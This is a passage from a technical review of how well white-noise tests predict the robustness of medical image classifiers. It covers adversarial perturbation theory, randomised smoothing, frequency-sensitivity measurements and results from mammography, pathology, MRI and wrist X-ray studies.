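White noise on a 224 by 224 greyscale image has a total size ‖n‖ of about σ√d = 224σ. It moves the score by about σ‖g‖. A perturbation of the same total size that points along g moves it by 224σ‖g‖. The worst direction is therefore √d = 224 times as effective as random noise of the same size. (For a colour image the factor is 388.)

In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) prove this relation for linear classifiers, up to constants, and for others whose boundary between answers is nearly flat. They report that it also accurately predicted the behaviour of deep networks. The random noise needed to change an answer is about √d times as large as the smallest perturbation that would change it, so a network can withstand heavy grain but fail after an invisible change.

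Drawing more noise does little to close this gap. Among 10,000 draws, the largest push towards an error is about four times a typical one. Searching is far more effective, even within tight limits. Fawzi and colleagues considered someone who is limited to m randomly chosen patterns but can pick the most harmful combination of them. The perturbation needed to cause an error then falls from √d times the minimum to √(d/m) times. If m is 1% of d, which is about 500 patterns for a 224 by 224 image, a perturbation ten times the minimum is enough.

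The factor of 224 is the upper limit on how much larger a perturbation's effect can be than that of white noise with the same total size (norm). It doesn't predict what will happen in a hospital, because scanner noise isn't chosen to point in the worst direction. The 6.3-fold increase in the example is far below this limit.

### Errors under noise and the nearest error

White noise measures ‖g‖, and a defender of the test can reply that this is exactly the quantity a tester needs. No perturbation of size ‖δ‖ can move a linear score by more than ‖g‖‖δ‖, whatever its frequency. The distance from an image to its nearest error is therefore m/‖g‖, and the error rate under white noise reveals it. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, write the relation for a linear model as

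distance to the nearest error = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

where μ is the error rate under noise of strength σ, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. A model that errs on 1% of copies at σ = 0.1 has an error at a distance of 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23.

Neural networks are not linear, so the researchers tested whether the formula still applied. For each test photograph, they found the noise strength that causes 1% errors, then searched for the closest error they could find. The results for most images lay near the line the formula predicts. This held for networks trained normally, on noise, or on deliberate attacks, although the attack-trained network's errors were somewhat farther away than predicted. Several published defences against attack, which other researchers had already shown to be ineffective, also brought no improvement under Gaussian noise, so a simple noise test would have exposed them.

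Even without flatness, the typical noisy copy lies within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error for any classifier whose error rate μ under Gaussian noise is below one half. A high error rate under noise therefore proves that other errors are close by, but a low rate does not prove that they are far away, because the inequality only sets an upper limit on the distance. In one network for handwritten digits, Ford and colleagues found that training had improved robustness to small perturbations without improving performance in noise.

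The noise test does give a limit that holds for every frequency, but that limit is far too small to cover the coloured noise in the comparison. In the example, a margin of 3 white-noise standard deviations puts the nearest error at a distance of 3σ, so no smaller perturbation can change the answer. Noise of any colour at the tested strength has a total size of 224σ, about 75 times as large.

### Randomised smoothing

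A stronger reply turns the noise test into a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a new classifier out of an existing one. It adds white Gaussian noise to the image many times, runs the original classifier on each copy, and returns the most common answer. If the original gives that answer with a probability of at least p, above one half, then no perturbation smaller than

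R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer of the new, smoothed classifier. The proof makes no assumption about the original network. It covers every direction in image space and hence every frequency.

For σ = 0.25 and 99% agreement, R = 0.25 × 2.326 ≈ 0.58. A change of this size, spread evenly over a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, alters each pixel by 0.58/224, or about 0.0026 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is two-thirds of one grey level in an ordinary image file. The noise used to obtain the guarantee was almost 100 times as large per pixel. Brightening the whole image by one grey level is a change of total size 0.88, which is outside the guarantee.

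The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a vendor who wants to rely on it has to sell that version. The original classifier may still change its answer after a much smaller perturbation, because the proof concerns the majority answer over many noisy copies of an image, not the answer on any single image. The two classifiers are the same only when the original is linear, in which case R is the true distance to the nearest error.

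That version has drawbacks. Cohen and colleagues trained the original network on noisy images, because a network trained without such noise often misclassifies them. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, their smoothed classifier was 67% accurate at σ = 0.25 and 44% at σ = 1.0. At σ = 0.25, it was both correct and provably stable within a distance of 0.5 for 49% of images. Certifying one image took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds. Prediction alone took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the classifier then returned no prediction for 12% of images.

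More copies cannot extend the guarantee very far. Even if every copy gets the same answer, certifying a distance of 4σ with 99.9% confidence takes about 100,000 of them. Better mathematics cannot extend it either, because Cohen and colleagues prove that R is the largest radius that the agreement rate alone can support. To say more about a particular kind of noise, a tester needs more information about the classifier, such as its gradient at each frequency.

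### Where the calculation stops working

The dot product is only the first term of an approximation, and it becomes less accurate as the noise grows. Han and colleagues found that their formula matched direct counts well for weak noise and less well for strong noise. It stayed accurate over a wider range of noise strengths for networks trained to have small gradients, which are closer to linear. Fawzi and colleagues assume that the boundary between answers curves very little, and the limit on curvature gets stricter as images get larger. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a network that breaks it may still behave as predicted.

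The variance formula leaves out the next term in the approximation, which depends on the score's curvature and does not average to zero. For white noise, this term shifts the average score by ½σ² times the summed curvature of the score over all pixels. Doubling σ doubles the random scatter but quadruples this shift. If the shift differs between diseased and healthy patients, it can reverse their order. That may be why the model Jiu and colleagues tested ranked pneumothorax cases backwards under extreme photon noise, though clipping could also be the cause.

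Unlike white noise, blur removes signal and adds nothing random. It multiplies each wave in the image by a factor between 0 and 1, with the smallest factors at high frequencies. For slight blur, the dot product still gives the change in score, but the perturbation is now the lost detail. This perturbation does not average to zero over repeated tests, and its size depends on the image spectrum. In a mammogram, blur may weaken every microcalcification at once and push the score towards "healthy" each time, a shift that the variance under white noise does not predict.

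The theory works well for faults that resemble white noise. Franceschi and colleagues used it to predict how coarsely a photograph's brightness values can be rounded before VGG-19 changes its answer. The prediction was close for 8,000 images. With some added dither, most kept their label when cut to a few bits per value. Loss of contrast behaves differently. When Ford and colleagues trained a photograph classifier on Gaussian noise, its accuracy rose from 40.3% to 67.5% under such noise but fell from 45.2% to 39.0% under reduced contrast.

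## Which spatial frequencies clinical classifiers depend on

A white-noise score adds up a classifier's sensitivity over all frequencies, so researchers have to measure frequencies separately to learn which ones matter. They add one wave at a time, take the Fourier transform of the gradient, or filter out a band of frequencies. Researchers developed these methods mostly on ordinary photographs, and few have applied them to clinical classifiers. In the clinical results so far, the frequencies that matter differ between types of image, and even between types of lesion in the same mammogram.

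### The Fourier heat map

A Fourier heat map shows how often a classifier goes wrong when a tester adds a single wave pattern to its images. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, made their maps in four steps:

- Choose one frequency and direction, and make a pattern that contains only that wave, scaled to a total size (norm) of 1.
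- Multiply the pattern by a fixed size v and, at random, by +1 or −1.
- Add it to every test image, run the classifier, and record the error rate.
- Repeat this for the other waves, and plot each error rate as a coloured dot, with the lowest frequencies at the centre of the map.

Every wave has the same total size, so a bright spot on the map means that the classifier is easy to disturb at that frequency. The method needs only the classifier's predictions, so a hospital could apply it to a closed product. But it is slow, because an image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 25,000 distinct waves, and each one requires a run through the test set. For their ImageNet maps, Yin and colleagues tested only the 63 by 63 block of lowest frequencies, which still contains almost 2,000 waves. A normally trained network was highly sensitive to all but the very lowest of these frequencies.

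Tsuzuku and Sato (2018) made an earlier map, in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, by counting changed answers instead of errors. They also explained why single waves are so effective. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in the image, so a wave that enters comes out at the same frequency, only stronger or weaker. They proved that for a stack of such layers with no nonlinear or downsampling steps, the most sensitive direction is a single wave. Real networks have those steps, but the prediction held up fairly well. A single wave that changed each pixel value by at most 8% of the brightness range changed about 70% of the answers from various photograph classifiers. The most harmful waves often had middle frequencies.

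### The Fourier transform of the gradient

The gradient directly gives the frequency sensitivity that the heat map estimates by trial. Krishnamachari and colleagues compute the gradient of the classifier's loss (its error measure in training) for one image, take the gradient's Fourier transform, and square the strength of each wave. They add up the squares for all waves of the same frequency, whatever their direction, and divide each sum by the total. The average over 1,000 images is a profile of the classifier's sensitivity from low to high frequencies. Each image takes one gradient calculation instead of thousands of runs, but the tester needs access to the network's internals.

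For a classifier with two answers, each value in the profile is roughly the share of the score's variance under white noise that comes from the corresponding frequency. The profile would rise with frequency even for a classifier equally sensitive to every wave, because a high frequency includes waves in more distinct directions than a low one. Because the values are proportions, two classifiers can have identical profiles even if one is ten times as sensitive overall.

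Among photograph classifiers, InceptionV3 was more sensitive to low frequencies, while a vision transformer (a network that compares patches of an image) was sensitive to middle and high ones. Sensitivity also depended on the training images. Networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs of objects, were most sensitive to high frequencies, and those trained on photographs of house numbers to low ones.

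### Filtering out a band

Testers can measure how much a classifier depends on a band of spatial frequencies by removing that band from the images and measuring how far the classifier's performance falls. To remove the band, they take each image's Fourier transform, set the band to zero and transform the result back. A low-pass filter removes the high frequencies, and a high-pass filter removes the low ones.

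Filtering can give a different ranking of frequencies from a heat map because it takes away a signal that was already in the image, and the strength of that signal varies with frequency. For a linear classifier with sensitivity |G(k)| to wave k, the largest possible changes in the score are, up to a shared constant:

adding a wave of size v: v|G(k)|

removing the image's own wave, of size |X(k)|: |X(k)||G(k)|

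Suppose an image contains a low-frequency wave of size 100, to which the classifier has a sensitivity of 1, and a high-frequency wave of size 2, to which it has a sensitivity of 5. Adding a wave of size 10 moves the score by up to 10 at the low frequency and up to 50 at the high frequency. Removing the existing low-frequency wave moves the score by up to 100, while removing the high-frequency one moves it by up to 10. The heat map would therefore correctly show that the classifier is sensitive to fine detail, and the filter would correctly show that it depends on broad shading.

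A second difficulty is that a classifier may do badly on filtered images simply because they look unlike anything in its training set. The usual control is to train a new network on filtered images. If it performs as well as the old one did on unfiltered images, the missing frequencies contained nothing essential. But because the network is different, the control measures how much useful information a band contains, not how much of it the original classifier used. In related work on photographs, *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) suggests that training on filtered images makes the removed frequencies less available but does not discourage a network from relying on them. It offers this as an explanation for why such training did not improve resistance to attacks.

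The methods sometimes agree. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) compared added noise and filtering, band by band, on two models that answer questions about images. With both methods, accuracy fell most at the frequencies where the models had the highest contrast sensitivity. The methods disagree on networks trained on noisy photographs. In Yin and colleagues' heat maps, this training made networks much less sensitive to added high-frequency waves. But a noise-trained network that Krishnamachari and colleagues tested still depended on high-frequency detail. Under a strong low-pass filter, its accuracy was only 36.7%, compared with 54.2% for a normally trained network.

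### The NYU mammography study

The clearest comparison of filtering and white noise on clinical classifiers is *Understanding the robustness of deep neural network classifiers for breast cancer screening* (Oleszkiewicz, Makino and colleagues, 2020). It tested two mammogram classifiers from New York University that had performed at the level of radiologists. The Deep Multi-View classifier (DMV) takes the four standard images of an exam together. The Globally-Aware Multiple Instance Classifier (GMIC) takes one image, selects suspicious patches with a small network and analyzes them with a larger one. Both were trained on images from a collection of 229,426 screening exams, without filtering or added noise.

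The researchers set the filters' cut-off at 2 cycles per millimetre on the breast. One cycle at that frequency is half a millimetre long, so the low band contains the outline of the breast, most masses and nearly everything else visible at a glance. The high band contains the finest detail. They also cut each image into 64 squares and shuffled them, which destroys the overall layout. They compared each of these changes with white noise of the same average norm. A separate test used white noise with a fixed standard deviation of 1600, or 39% of the full brightness range of 0 to 4095.

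| Test images | AUC of DMV | AUC of GMIC |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Low frequencies removed | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| White noise of the same norm | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| High frequencies removed | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| White noise of the same norm | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Squares shuffled | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| White noise of the same norm | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| White noise, standard deviation 1600 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

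(The study gives the norm-matched results as differences, and the AUCs in the table follow by subtraction.)

Removing the low frequencies lowered DMV's AUC by 0.29, while norm-matched noise lowered it by only 0.14. For GMIC, removing the low frequencies lowered AUC by 0.13 more than the noise did. A tester who had only the noise results would have underestimated how much both classifiers depend on broad structure.

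By contrast, removing the high frequencies lowered DMV's AUC by only 0.01 more than norm-matched noise did, which is close to no difference. For GMIC, removing them lowered AUC by 0.04, while noise of the same norm lowered it by 0.14, so the noise overstated GMIC's reliance on high frequencies more than threefold. GMIC was sensitive to added energy but could do without most of the signal above the cut-off, the same difference between sensitivity and reliance as in the example with two waves.

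The table of results gives no margins of error, so a difference of 0.01 may be due to chance. A filter with a sharp cut-off also leaves faint ripples beside edges, which could themselves worsen the classifiers' performance. Oleszkiewicz and colleagues chose their changes to test whether mammogram classifiers share the known weaknesses of photograph classifiers, not for clinical realism, and no mammography machine produces images without low frequencies. The extra losses of 0.15 and 0.13 show what the classifiers depend on, but they do not predict a failure that a hospital would see.

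### Why some sensitivity to fine detail is desirable

Research on photographs usually treats sensitivity to the highest frequencies as a defect, because people recognise a dog or a car without them. Oleszkiewicz and colleagues argue that mammograms are different, because radiologists look for microcalcifications, which are small enough to look like noise and which fade or vanish under a low-pass filter. A classifier whose answers stayed the same when fine detail was removed would be ignoring microcalcifications.

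Most of the energy of white noise is at high frequencies, so a classifier can score well on a noise test by responding weakly to everything at those frequencies. The score cannot show whether the classifier distinguishes specks from grain or barely responds to either.

The argument assumes that low-pass filtering lowers performance by removing useful high-frequency information, not merely by producing blurred images unlike those the classifier was trained on. To check this, the researchers retrained GMIC with the filter applied in both training and testing. Its performance still fell as the filter became stronger, which supports the assumption. They did not repeat this control for DMV.

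A follow-up by the same group, *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022), shows that the argument holds for only some cancers. The researchers gave 720 exams to ten radiologists and to the networks, with nine levels of smooth low-pass filtering from none to severe. They analysed microcalcifications separately from soft tissue lesions, which include masses.

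For microcalcifications, filtering made both the radiologists and the networks worse. Retraining the networks on filtered images helped only slightly, so the loss came at least partly from missing information. For soft tissue lesions, filtering had almost no effect on the radiologists but clearly harmed the networks. Retraining restored nearly all of the networks' ability to separate cancers from other cases. The task therefore did not require the high frequencies, and the original networks had failed mainly because the filtered images were unfamiliar. Pooling the two groups of lesions hides this difference by making radiologists and networks appear about equally sensitive to filtering. The groups were small, however, with only 26 malignant cases of microcalcifications.

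Makino and colleagues also asked seven radiologists to mark the most suspicious regions in 120 of the exams. For soft tissue lesions, filtering only the area outside those regions harmed the networks' performance about as much as filtering the whole image. The networks were not necessarily using irrelevant texture, because detail outside those regions may also carry signs of cancer. Raat and Evans (2023), in *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms*, showed high-pass filtered mammograms to 34 expert radiologists. Some of the images came from women who had no visible lesion at the time but developed cancer two to three years later. Two of the four filter strengths improved the radiologists' performance on these images. This suggests that fine detail away from any visible lesion can be informative, but the result needs repeating because the two effective strengths were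 not neighbours on the scale.

A tester cannot tell from the frequency alone whether a classifier's sensitivity to it is good or bad. A mammogram classifier's output should change when microcalcifications are lost, but the classifier should still detect a mass when the image is slightly blurred.

### Other clinical images

The most direct recent measurement comes from pathology, and it points to low frequencies instead. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise 14 classes in about 77,000 images of colorectal tissue. They then removed one frequency component at a time from the test images and recorded the drop in accuracy. A few of the lowest components accounted for most of the accuracy of ResNet-50, a common convolutional network. The lowest component contributed 24%, which rose to 33% and 35% when the researchers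 shrank the images from 224 pixels across to 112 and 56.

Şirin and colleagues then removed some of the lowest-frequency components from both the training and the test images, and accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.88. Unlike the classifier in the NYU study's control, which had needed the missing band, this network did better without it, because it had been relying on shading and camera effects although the finer texture predicted the tissue type better. They call this a low-frequency shortcut. White noise has hardly any energy in those few components, so a noise test would barely affect the signal the network depended on most.

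The pattern was similar in a smaller convolutional network and two vision transformers, but not in two large models pretrained on pathology images. Removing the lowest-frequency components at first left Hibou-L's accuracy at about 0.90, but sharply reduced CONCH's from 0.82. Models pretrained on pathology images can therefore depend on different spatial frequencies.

Other pathology results also depend on the kind of image. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) compared networks trained on infrared images of tissue, which record a chemical spectrum at every pixel, with networks trained on ordinary stained slides. Over 70% of the infrared networks' response was below 3.5 cycles per image. On stained slides, accuracy fell steadily as the researchers removed spatial detail and retrained, and it dropped by more than 20% when only the average colour was left. The stained-slide result fits poorly with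 the colorectal result, where retraining without high frequencies made little difference, though the two studies used different tasks. *Fourier Transform Multiple Instance Learning for Whole Slide Image Classification* (2025) found that low frequencies contributed most to a network component that reads Fourier coefficients directly, but an ordinary classifier that works on pixels may behave differently.

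For chest X-rays, the newest evidence is indirect. In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), Halimi, Themyr and Abreu grouped test images by the shape of their frequency spectrum. For three network designs, they found that AUC varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same size and disease mix. But they did not alter any frequencies, and their main comparison pooled images from four collections, so some of the variation may come from other differences between the collections.

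Brain MRI contrasts with mammography. *FDP* (2025) applied high-pass filters to scans with lesions and measured how well a detector's marked area overlapped the true lesion, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap fell below 0.1 even with a filter that kept about 80% of the frequencies, because these lesions are smooth patches rather than specks. The detector looks for anything abnormal and does not sort scans into diagnoses, so the result is better evidence about the lesions than about classifiers. In *SFNet* (2025), a classifier for Alzheimer's disease, the learned filters emphasised high frequencies in the early layers and lower or more evenly spread ones in the deeper layers, but these filters do not show how the classifier's final answer would change if those frequencies were removed.

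Retinal researchers have mostly built frequency bands into their networks instead of measuring sensitivity to them. *RetiWave-Mamba* (2026), for example, processes the coarse and fine parts of a retinal scan separately. Its design had to account for the mix of diagnostic texture and speckle noise in the fine part, the same difficulty that microcalcifications pose in a mammogram.

*Feature-Spectral Fragility in Segmentation* (2026) altered the frequency content of signals inside three kinds of segmentation network, not in the input image. How strongly the output depended on these frequencies varied with the dataset, and the sensitive layers varied with the network design. Training on images with altered spectra made the networks more robust to changes in the input, but they remained sensitive to changes in their internal signals.

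Few studies have directly measured which spatial frequencies clinical classifiers depend on, and none of the studies discussed here measured a CT classifier. Their results conflict too much for a tester to use another model's frequency profile, even if that model classifies the same type of scan. Some of the missing measurements would take little work. Sengupta and Anastasio have already computed gradients for classifiers of retinal scans and chest X-rays in their work on Fisher information, and a Fourier transform of those gradients would give the profiles.

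## What a good noise score says about other image faults

A good noise score is some evidence that a classifier will also perform well on JPEG-compressed images, and weaker evidence that it will perform well on blurred ones. It can be misleading about contrast, because a common way of improving noise scores makes some models worse when contrast drops. The clearest results come from photographs. Medical studies show similar mismatches, but few test enough models to measure how well noise scores agree with other scores.

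### The noise-training trade-off

Training a model on noisy images can improve its noise score, but Yin and colleagues explain why it can also make the model worse at handling other faults. Photographs have most of their power at low frequencies, so white noise hides faint fine detail but leaves broad shading visible. A model trained on such images learns to ignore fine detail and rely on low frequencies. This helps against noise and other faults that mainly alter high frequencies. Fog and reduced contrast mainly alter low frequencies, so they can harm this model's performance more.

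The researchers compared several training methods on CIFAR-10-C, which adds 15 kinds of fault at five strengths to the CIFAR-10 photographs. Adversarial training uses images that an algorithm has altered to cause errors. AutoAugment applies a variety of image transformations, but the researchers removed its brightness and contrast changes. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five strengths, and the noise column also averages over three kinds of noise.

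| Training | Clean | Noise | JPEG | Gaussian blur | Fog | Reduced contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96% | 64% | 80% | 73% | 90% | 82% |
| With Gaussian noise | 94% | 89% | 91% | 79% | 72% | 57% |
| Adversarial | 87% | 78% | 85% | 82% | 73% | 77% |
| AutoAugment | 97% | 82% | 81% | 88% | 95% | 95% |

Noise training raised accuracy under noise by 25 points and lowered it under reduced contrast by 25 points. Yin and colleagues also cite an earlier result from Ford and colleagues, in which adversarial training cut accuracy under the most severe contrast change from 85.66% to 55.29%. (The starting figure is higher than the 82% average in the table, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.)

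Two further experiments support the explanation. When the researchers confined noise of a fixed norm to the very lowest frequencies, the ordinary model made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained and adversarially trained ones. They also trained a model behind a low-pass filter, which forced it to use low frequencies without any noise training. Its accuracy rose from 64% to 70% under noise but fell from 82% to 69% under reduced contrast.

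How well noise scores rank models for other faults can be estimated from the published accuracies of six models: the four in the table and two trained behind filters. The rank correlation with the noise score is 0.83 for JPEG compression, 0.49 for Gaussian blur, 0.14 for motion blur, −0.31 for contrast and −0.37 for fog. These numbers are rough, because with only six models a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The researchers also chose models that differ in their use of frequencies, which probably exaggerates the conflict between doing well on noise and doing well on contrast or fog.

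AutoAugment avoids the trade-off. But a buyer who compared only noise scores would choose the noise-trained model, which scores 89% against 82%, and lose 38 points of accuracy under reduced contrast.

Even the agreement with JPEG compression is limited to compression of otherwise clean images. Ford and colleagues tested a photograph classifier trained with noise on the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. It was 57% accurate when they added the noise directly, but only 10% accurate on the benchmark's published copies, which were compressed after the noise was added. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions. A tester who adds noise without then compressing the images could therefore miss a failure that appears when a hospital compresses its noisy images.

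### The fog counterexample

White noise may fail to prepare a model for fog because it has the wrong frequencies, so Yin and colleagues tested noise matched to fog. They measured how strongly fog changes each frequency in a photograph, on average, and generated random noise with the same strength at each frequency. Training on this "fog noise" made the model more robust to added low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on fog fell at every strength, from 96% to 91% in the lightest fog and from 74% to 46% in the heaviest.

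Yin and colleagues suggest that a model can easily learn to ignore high frequencies, which contain little of a photograph's power, but cannot ignore low ones without losing much of the picture. The way they made the noise suggests another reason. They gave each wave in it an independent random strength, whereas the waves in fog line up to form a haze that also fades the scene behind it. A spectrum shows how strong the waves are, but not how they line up with one another or with the image.

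Coloured noise is a reasonable substitute for a scanner's random noise with the same spectrum, but not for every fault with that spectrum. In MRI, for example, uneven sensitivity of the receiving coils can cast a smooth shadow across the image. Random low-frequency noise could match the shadow's spectrum and still be a poor test of how a classifier handles the shadow.

### The MedMNIST-C benchmark

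*MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) is a similar collection of faults for medical imaging. It alters the test images of 12 public datasets covering nine types of imaging, again at five strengths, with faults chosen to suit each dataset. All datasets get JPEG compression and pixelation, which the benchmark calls digital faults. Among the other faults, chest X-rays get blur, four kinds of noise, and changes of brightness, contrast and gamma, while breast ultrasound gets speckle and motion blur. Tissue slides get stain deposits, air bubbles, blur and colour changes but no noise, so a good MedMNIST-C score on tissue slides does not show how well a classifier handles noise.

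The main score compares a model's errors with those of AlexNet, an old network that serves as a yardstick:

score for a fault = 100 × (model's errors, summed over five strengths) / (AlexNet's errors, summed likewise)

Errors are balanced, so each class counts equally however many patients it has. A score of 80 means 20% less error than AlexNet. A second score first subtracts each model's error on clean images, so it measures only the error the fault adds.

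Di Salvo and colleagues trained five networks without any special protection. The last row of the table is a calculation from their results.

| Network | Noise | Colour | Blur | Digital | Task-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet50 | 110 | 148 | 123 | 177 | 95 |
| DenseNet121 | 124 | 124 | 100 | 145 | 78 |
| VGG16 | 87 | 84 | 91 | 128 | 80 |
| ViT-B/16 | 50 | 80 | 77 | 74 | 71 |
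| Rank correlation with noise | – | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

The colour faults include brightness and contrast, so the agreement of 0.90 is the opposite of the result for photographs. This is probably because none of these networks had trained on noise. They differ in general quality, which moves all their scores in the same direction, and the main score adds to this effect by counting errors that a model also makes on clean images. A noise score may therefore be fairly informative when a buyer compares models trained in the ordinary way, but much less so when one developer has trained for the test.

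The agreement is weakest for task-specific faults, such as air bubbles on a slide or the black corners left by a skin microscope. DenseNet121 ranked last of the five networks under noise but second under these faults. The noise and task-specific columns draw on partly different datasets, which could explain some of the mismatch. Also, with only five networks, a correlation of at least 0.90, positive or negative, arises by chance about one time in twelve.

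Di Salvo and colleagues also tested whether training on some faults helps a classifier handle others. They trained a ResNet18 on every group of faults except the one they then tested. Averaged over the 12 datasets, this raised the AUC on faulty images by 4.0 points, about as much as RandAugment, a generic set of image changes. The gain was 9.2 points when training included the tested faults, so more than half of it came from training on those faults.

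### Clean accuracy against accuracy on faulty images

A classifier that scores well on clean images may not be robust to other faults either. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, ResNet-50 was more accurate than the smaller ResNet-18 on clean tissue images but not consistently more robust under six common faults. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*. They argue that medical classifiers rely partly on nonrobust features, which are patterns that help predict the diagnosis but that a tiny, deliberately designed change can turn into evidence for a different diagnosis.

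To show that such patterns exist, the researchers trained a network and then altered each training image by at most four grey levels per pixel, so that the network gave a randomly chosen wrong answer. They relabelled each image with that wrong answer and trained a new network on the result. To a radiologist, the new training set would look like ordinary images with random labels. Yet the new network correctly classified 59% of unaltered tissue images (guessing would give 11%) and 82% of unaltered chest X-rays (guessing would give 50%). It could only have learned to do this from the almost invisible changes.

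The researchers then used adversarial training to discourage the networks from relying on these patterns, and tested them on MedMNIST-C. For tissue images, accuracy on clean images fell from 88.55% to 76.08%, while accuracy on faulty images rose from 24.89% to 45.78%. For retinal scans made by optical coherence tomography, clean accuracy fell from 82.90% to 72.60% and faulty-image accuracy rose from 27.72% to 60.90%. The exception was pneumonia on chest X-rays, where adversarial training did not give the best result on faulty images.

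The tissue result is encouraging because MedMNIST-C does not add noise to tissue slides, so the whole gain came from other faults. It appears to conflict with the finding that adversarial training made photograph classifiers less accurate under reduced contrast. But Mouton and colleagues report only averages over all faults, and an average can rise by 21 points while accuracy under one fault falls. They used images only 32 pixels across and did not test scans from other hospitals. The 45.78% result is a large improvement but still far too low for clinical use.

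### Brain MRI artefacts

MRI allows a more demanding comparison because its common artefacts differ so much in frequency. Mielcarz, Klaaby and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026), in *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?*, tested five encoders, networks that turn a scan into a list of numbers on which developers can build a classifier. They started from the scans of 95 patients with brain tumours and made 13,300 altered copies. An MRI scanner records the strength of each wave directly, in a grid called k-space, and several of the artefacts arise there:

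- Rician noise is random noise as it appears after the scanner discards the sign of its signal. It also brightens dark areas. At the strongest setting, a black background rises to about 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1.
- Ghosting adds faint, displaced copies of the head. The researchers produced it by weakening every third line of k-space.
- Gibbs ringing puts ripples beside sharp edges. It occurs when the outer part of k-space, which contains the high frequencies, is missing.
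- A k-space spike is a single value that is far too large. It covers the whole image with stripes.
- A bias field is a smooth change in brightness across the head.

The other two alterations were Gaussian blur and a change of contrast. The researchers measured whether an encoder kept the patients in the same arrangement relative to one another:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

X contains the encoder's numbers for the clean scans and Y those for the altered ones, with one row per patient and each column's average subtracted. The bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A CKA of 1 means the arrangement is unchanged, and lower values mean more distortion.

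| Encoder | Rician noise | Ghosting and Gibbs ringing | K-space spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3DINO | Small change | Small change | Gradual decline |
| NeuroVFM | Small change | Small change | Large change |
| Neuro-SimCLR | Sensitive | Small change | Large change |
| BrainFM | Large change | Large change | Large change |
| BrainIAC | Large change | Large change | Large change |

A noise test would have correctly flagged BrainFM and BrainIAC, which were also the most affected by blur. It would have missed NeuroVFM's weakness to spikes and overstated how much ghosting and ringing affect Neuro-SimCLR. The study presents its CKA values as graphs and gives no correlations between artefacts, so the agreement can only be described qualitatively.

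NeuroVFM's weakness to spikes is consistent with the noise score being an average, since the spikes concentrate their energy in just two waves. NeuroVFM had this weakness even though it was trained on 5.24 million scans, about 50 times as many as 3DINO.

CKA does not directly measure changes in diagnoses. Its formula subtracts averages, so an artefact that shifts every patient's numbers by the same amount leaves CKA at 1, even though the shift could change the answers of a classifier with a fixed threshold. As a separate check, the researchers ran TumorSynth, a program that outlines brain tissue and tumours, on the same altered scans. Ghosting disturbed its outlines most, followed by Rician noise and then spikes. On a scale where 1 is perfect overlap, the outlines' overlap with those from clean scans was 0.79 under the mildest ghosting and 0.69 under the strongest. A noise test would have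 found a real weakness in this program, but ghosting was a worse problem, even though it hardly affected three of the encoders.

### Faults of equal size in wrist X-rays

A noise test and a blur test can give different results simply because one fault was stronger. In *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification of Scaphoid Fracture*, Lin, Yoon and colleagues (2026) altered 640 X-rays of the scaphoid, a small wrist bone, and published the peak signal-to-noise ratio for most of the faults. Readers can use these ratios to compare faults of equal strength. Two faults with the same ratio change the pixels by the same amount overall, so they are norm-matched. The table's per-pixel changes and error counts are calculated from the published figures. CLAHE is a common filter that strengthens local contrast to make X-rays easier to read.

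| Fault | Typical change per pixel (of 255 grey levels) | Accuracy | Missed fractures (of 295) | False alarms (of 345) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 92.0% | 26 | 25 |
| Grey noise, σ = 4 | 4.0 | 84.2% | 36 | 65 |
| JPEG, strength 70 | 3.7 | 86.1% | 54 | 35 |
| Blur, σ = 2 pixels | 3.5 | 76.3% | 27 | 125 |
| Grey noise, σ = 6 | 6.0 | 77.3% | 35 | 110 |
| CLAHE, clip limit 5 | 42 | 77.0% | 136 | 11 |

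Blur lowered accuracy by 16 points, compared with 8 for noise of slightly greater size. A fracture line is thin enough for blur to remove it from the image, while mild noise leaves it visible. JPEG compression lowered accuracy about as much as noise did but caused more missed fractures and fewer false alarms.

The last two rows show a more serious problem. Strong noise and strong CLAHE, a contrast filter, gave almost the same accuracy, but noise mostly caused false alarms and CLAHE mostly caused missed fractures. A hospital that knew only the noise result would expect extra work for its radiologists, but would not expect the software to miss nearly half of all fractures when strong CLAHE was applied.

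Lin and colleagues also make a case for treating all faults alike. They pooled most of the altered images, sorted them into 25 groups by measured quality, and found that accuracy rose almost in a straight line with quality. But pooling averages out the differences between faults, and they left out CLAHE, the fault that fitted the trend least. The trend shows that worse images generally give worse results, but not that faults of equal size do equal harm.

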